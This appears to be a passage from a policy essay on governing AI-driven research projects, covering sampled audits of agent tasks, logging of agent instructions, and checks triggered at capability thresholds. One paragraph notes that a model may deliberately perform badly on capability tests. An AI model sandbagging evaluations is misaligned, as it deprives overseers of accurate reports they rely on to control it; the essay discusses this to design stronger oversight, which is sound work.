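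Reviewers who check a random sample of agent tasks can find common problems but will usually miss rare ones. If 1% of tasks showed a particular problem, such as unfavourable results that nobody followed up, a sample of 300 tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. To have the same chance of finding a problem that occurred once in 47,000 tasks, reviewers would need a sample of about 141,000.

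A chief scientist can weaken a human team through hints and small delays that leave no document to object to, but AI agents need instructions, and the project can log every version. Reviewers could ask for a list of the tests that changed during the quarter, who changed them, and which experiments stopped as a result. The leadership should not be able to edit or delete these logs, and the reviewers would need permission to see every compartment.

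### Rules that change at preset thresholds

Because nobody knows how fast AI will take over research, some checks could start automatically when AI reaches a certain level. The Responsible Governance Plan in the CERN for AI blueprint would work this way, so that the institution would not have to redesign itself in a crisis.

Changes to the institution could weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. Petropoulos and colleagues give the example of AI so dangerous that the institution needs wide security clearances, more vetting or more centralisation. Each of these would shrink the group of people who could contradict the leadership. A better rule would pair every increase in secrecy or automation with a new check.

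| Trigger | What the leadership gains | What must start at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| A model could give serious help to weapons makers | Work on its internals moves to the upper security tier | Cleared outside reviewers get the same access as staff |
| AI leads a quarter of research tasks | Agents may start routine experiments without approval | Minority teams get agents, and chips to run them, in proportion to their reserved share |
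| AI leads half of research tasks | Agents may propose changes to training methods | People from two schools of thought must approve any change to the agents' tests |
| Research may be going twice as fast as before | Nothing | Reports to the appointing body become monthly |

A project's leadership should not decide alone when the project has crossed a threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, from her reading of the November report and Anthropic's scaling policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own view of where it stood. The company had written the threshold, held the data and would decide whether the threshold had been crossed. Hastings-Woodhouse also points out that the policy allowed Anthropic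 to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

A directed project could start the new check by default unless an independent assessor certifies that the threshold has not been reached. For measures that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as monthly reports, the assessor could use the top of the plausible range. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so monthly reports would already have started under this rule. For a disruptive measure such as pausing a training run, the central estimate might be fairer, unless the danger was urgent.

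Capability tests can also fail because a model may deliberately perform badly on them. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require reports at regular dates, when a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. She notes that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would require six, three and two evaluations, respectively.

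The appointing body would need to set the triggers before the project's first large training run. An Executive Director who had not yet chosen a scientific approach or come to rely on 30,000 agents would have much less reason to object.
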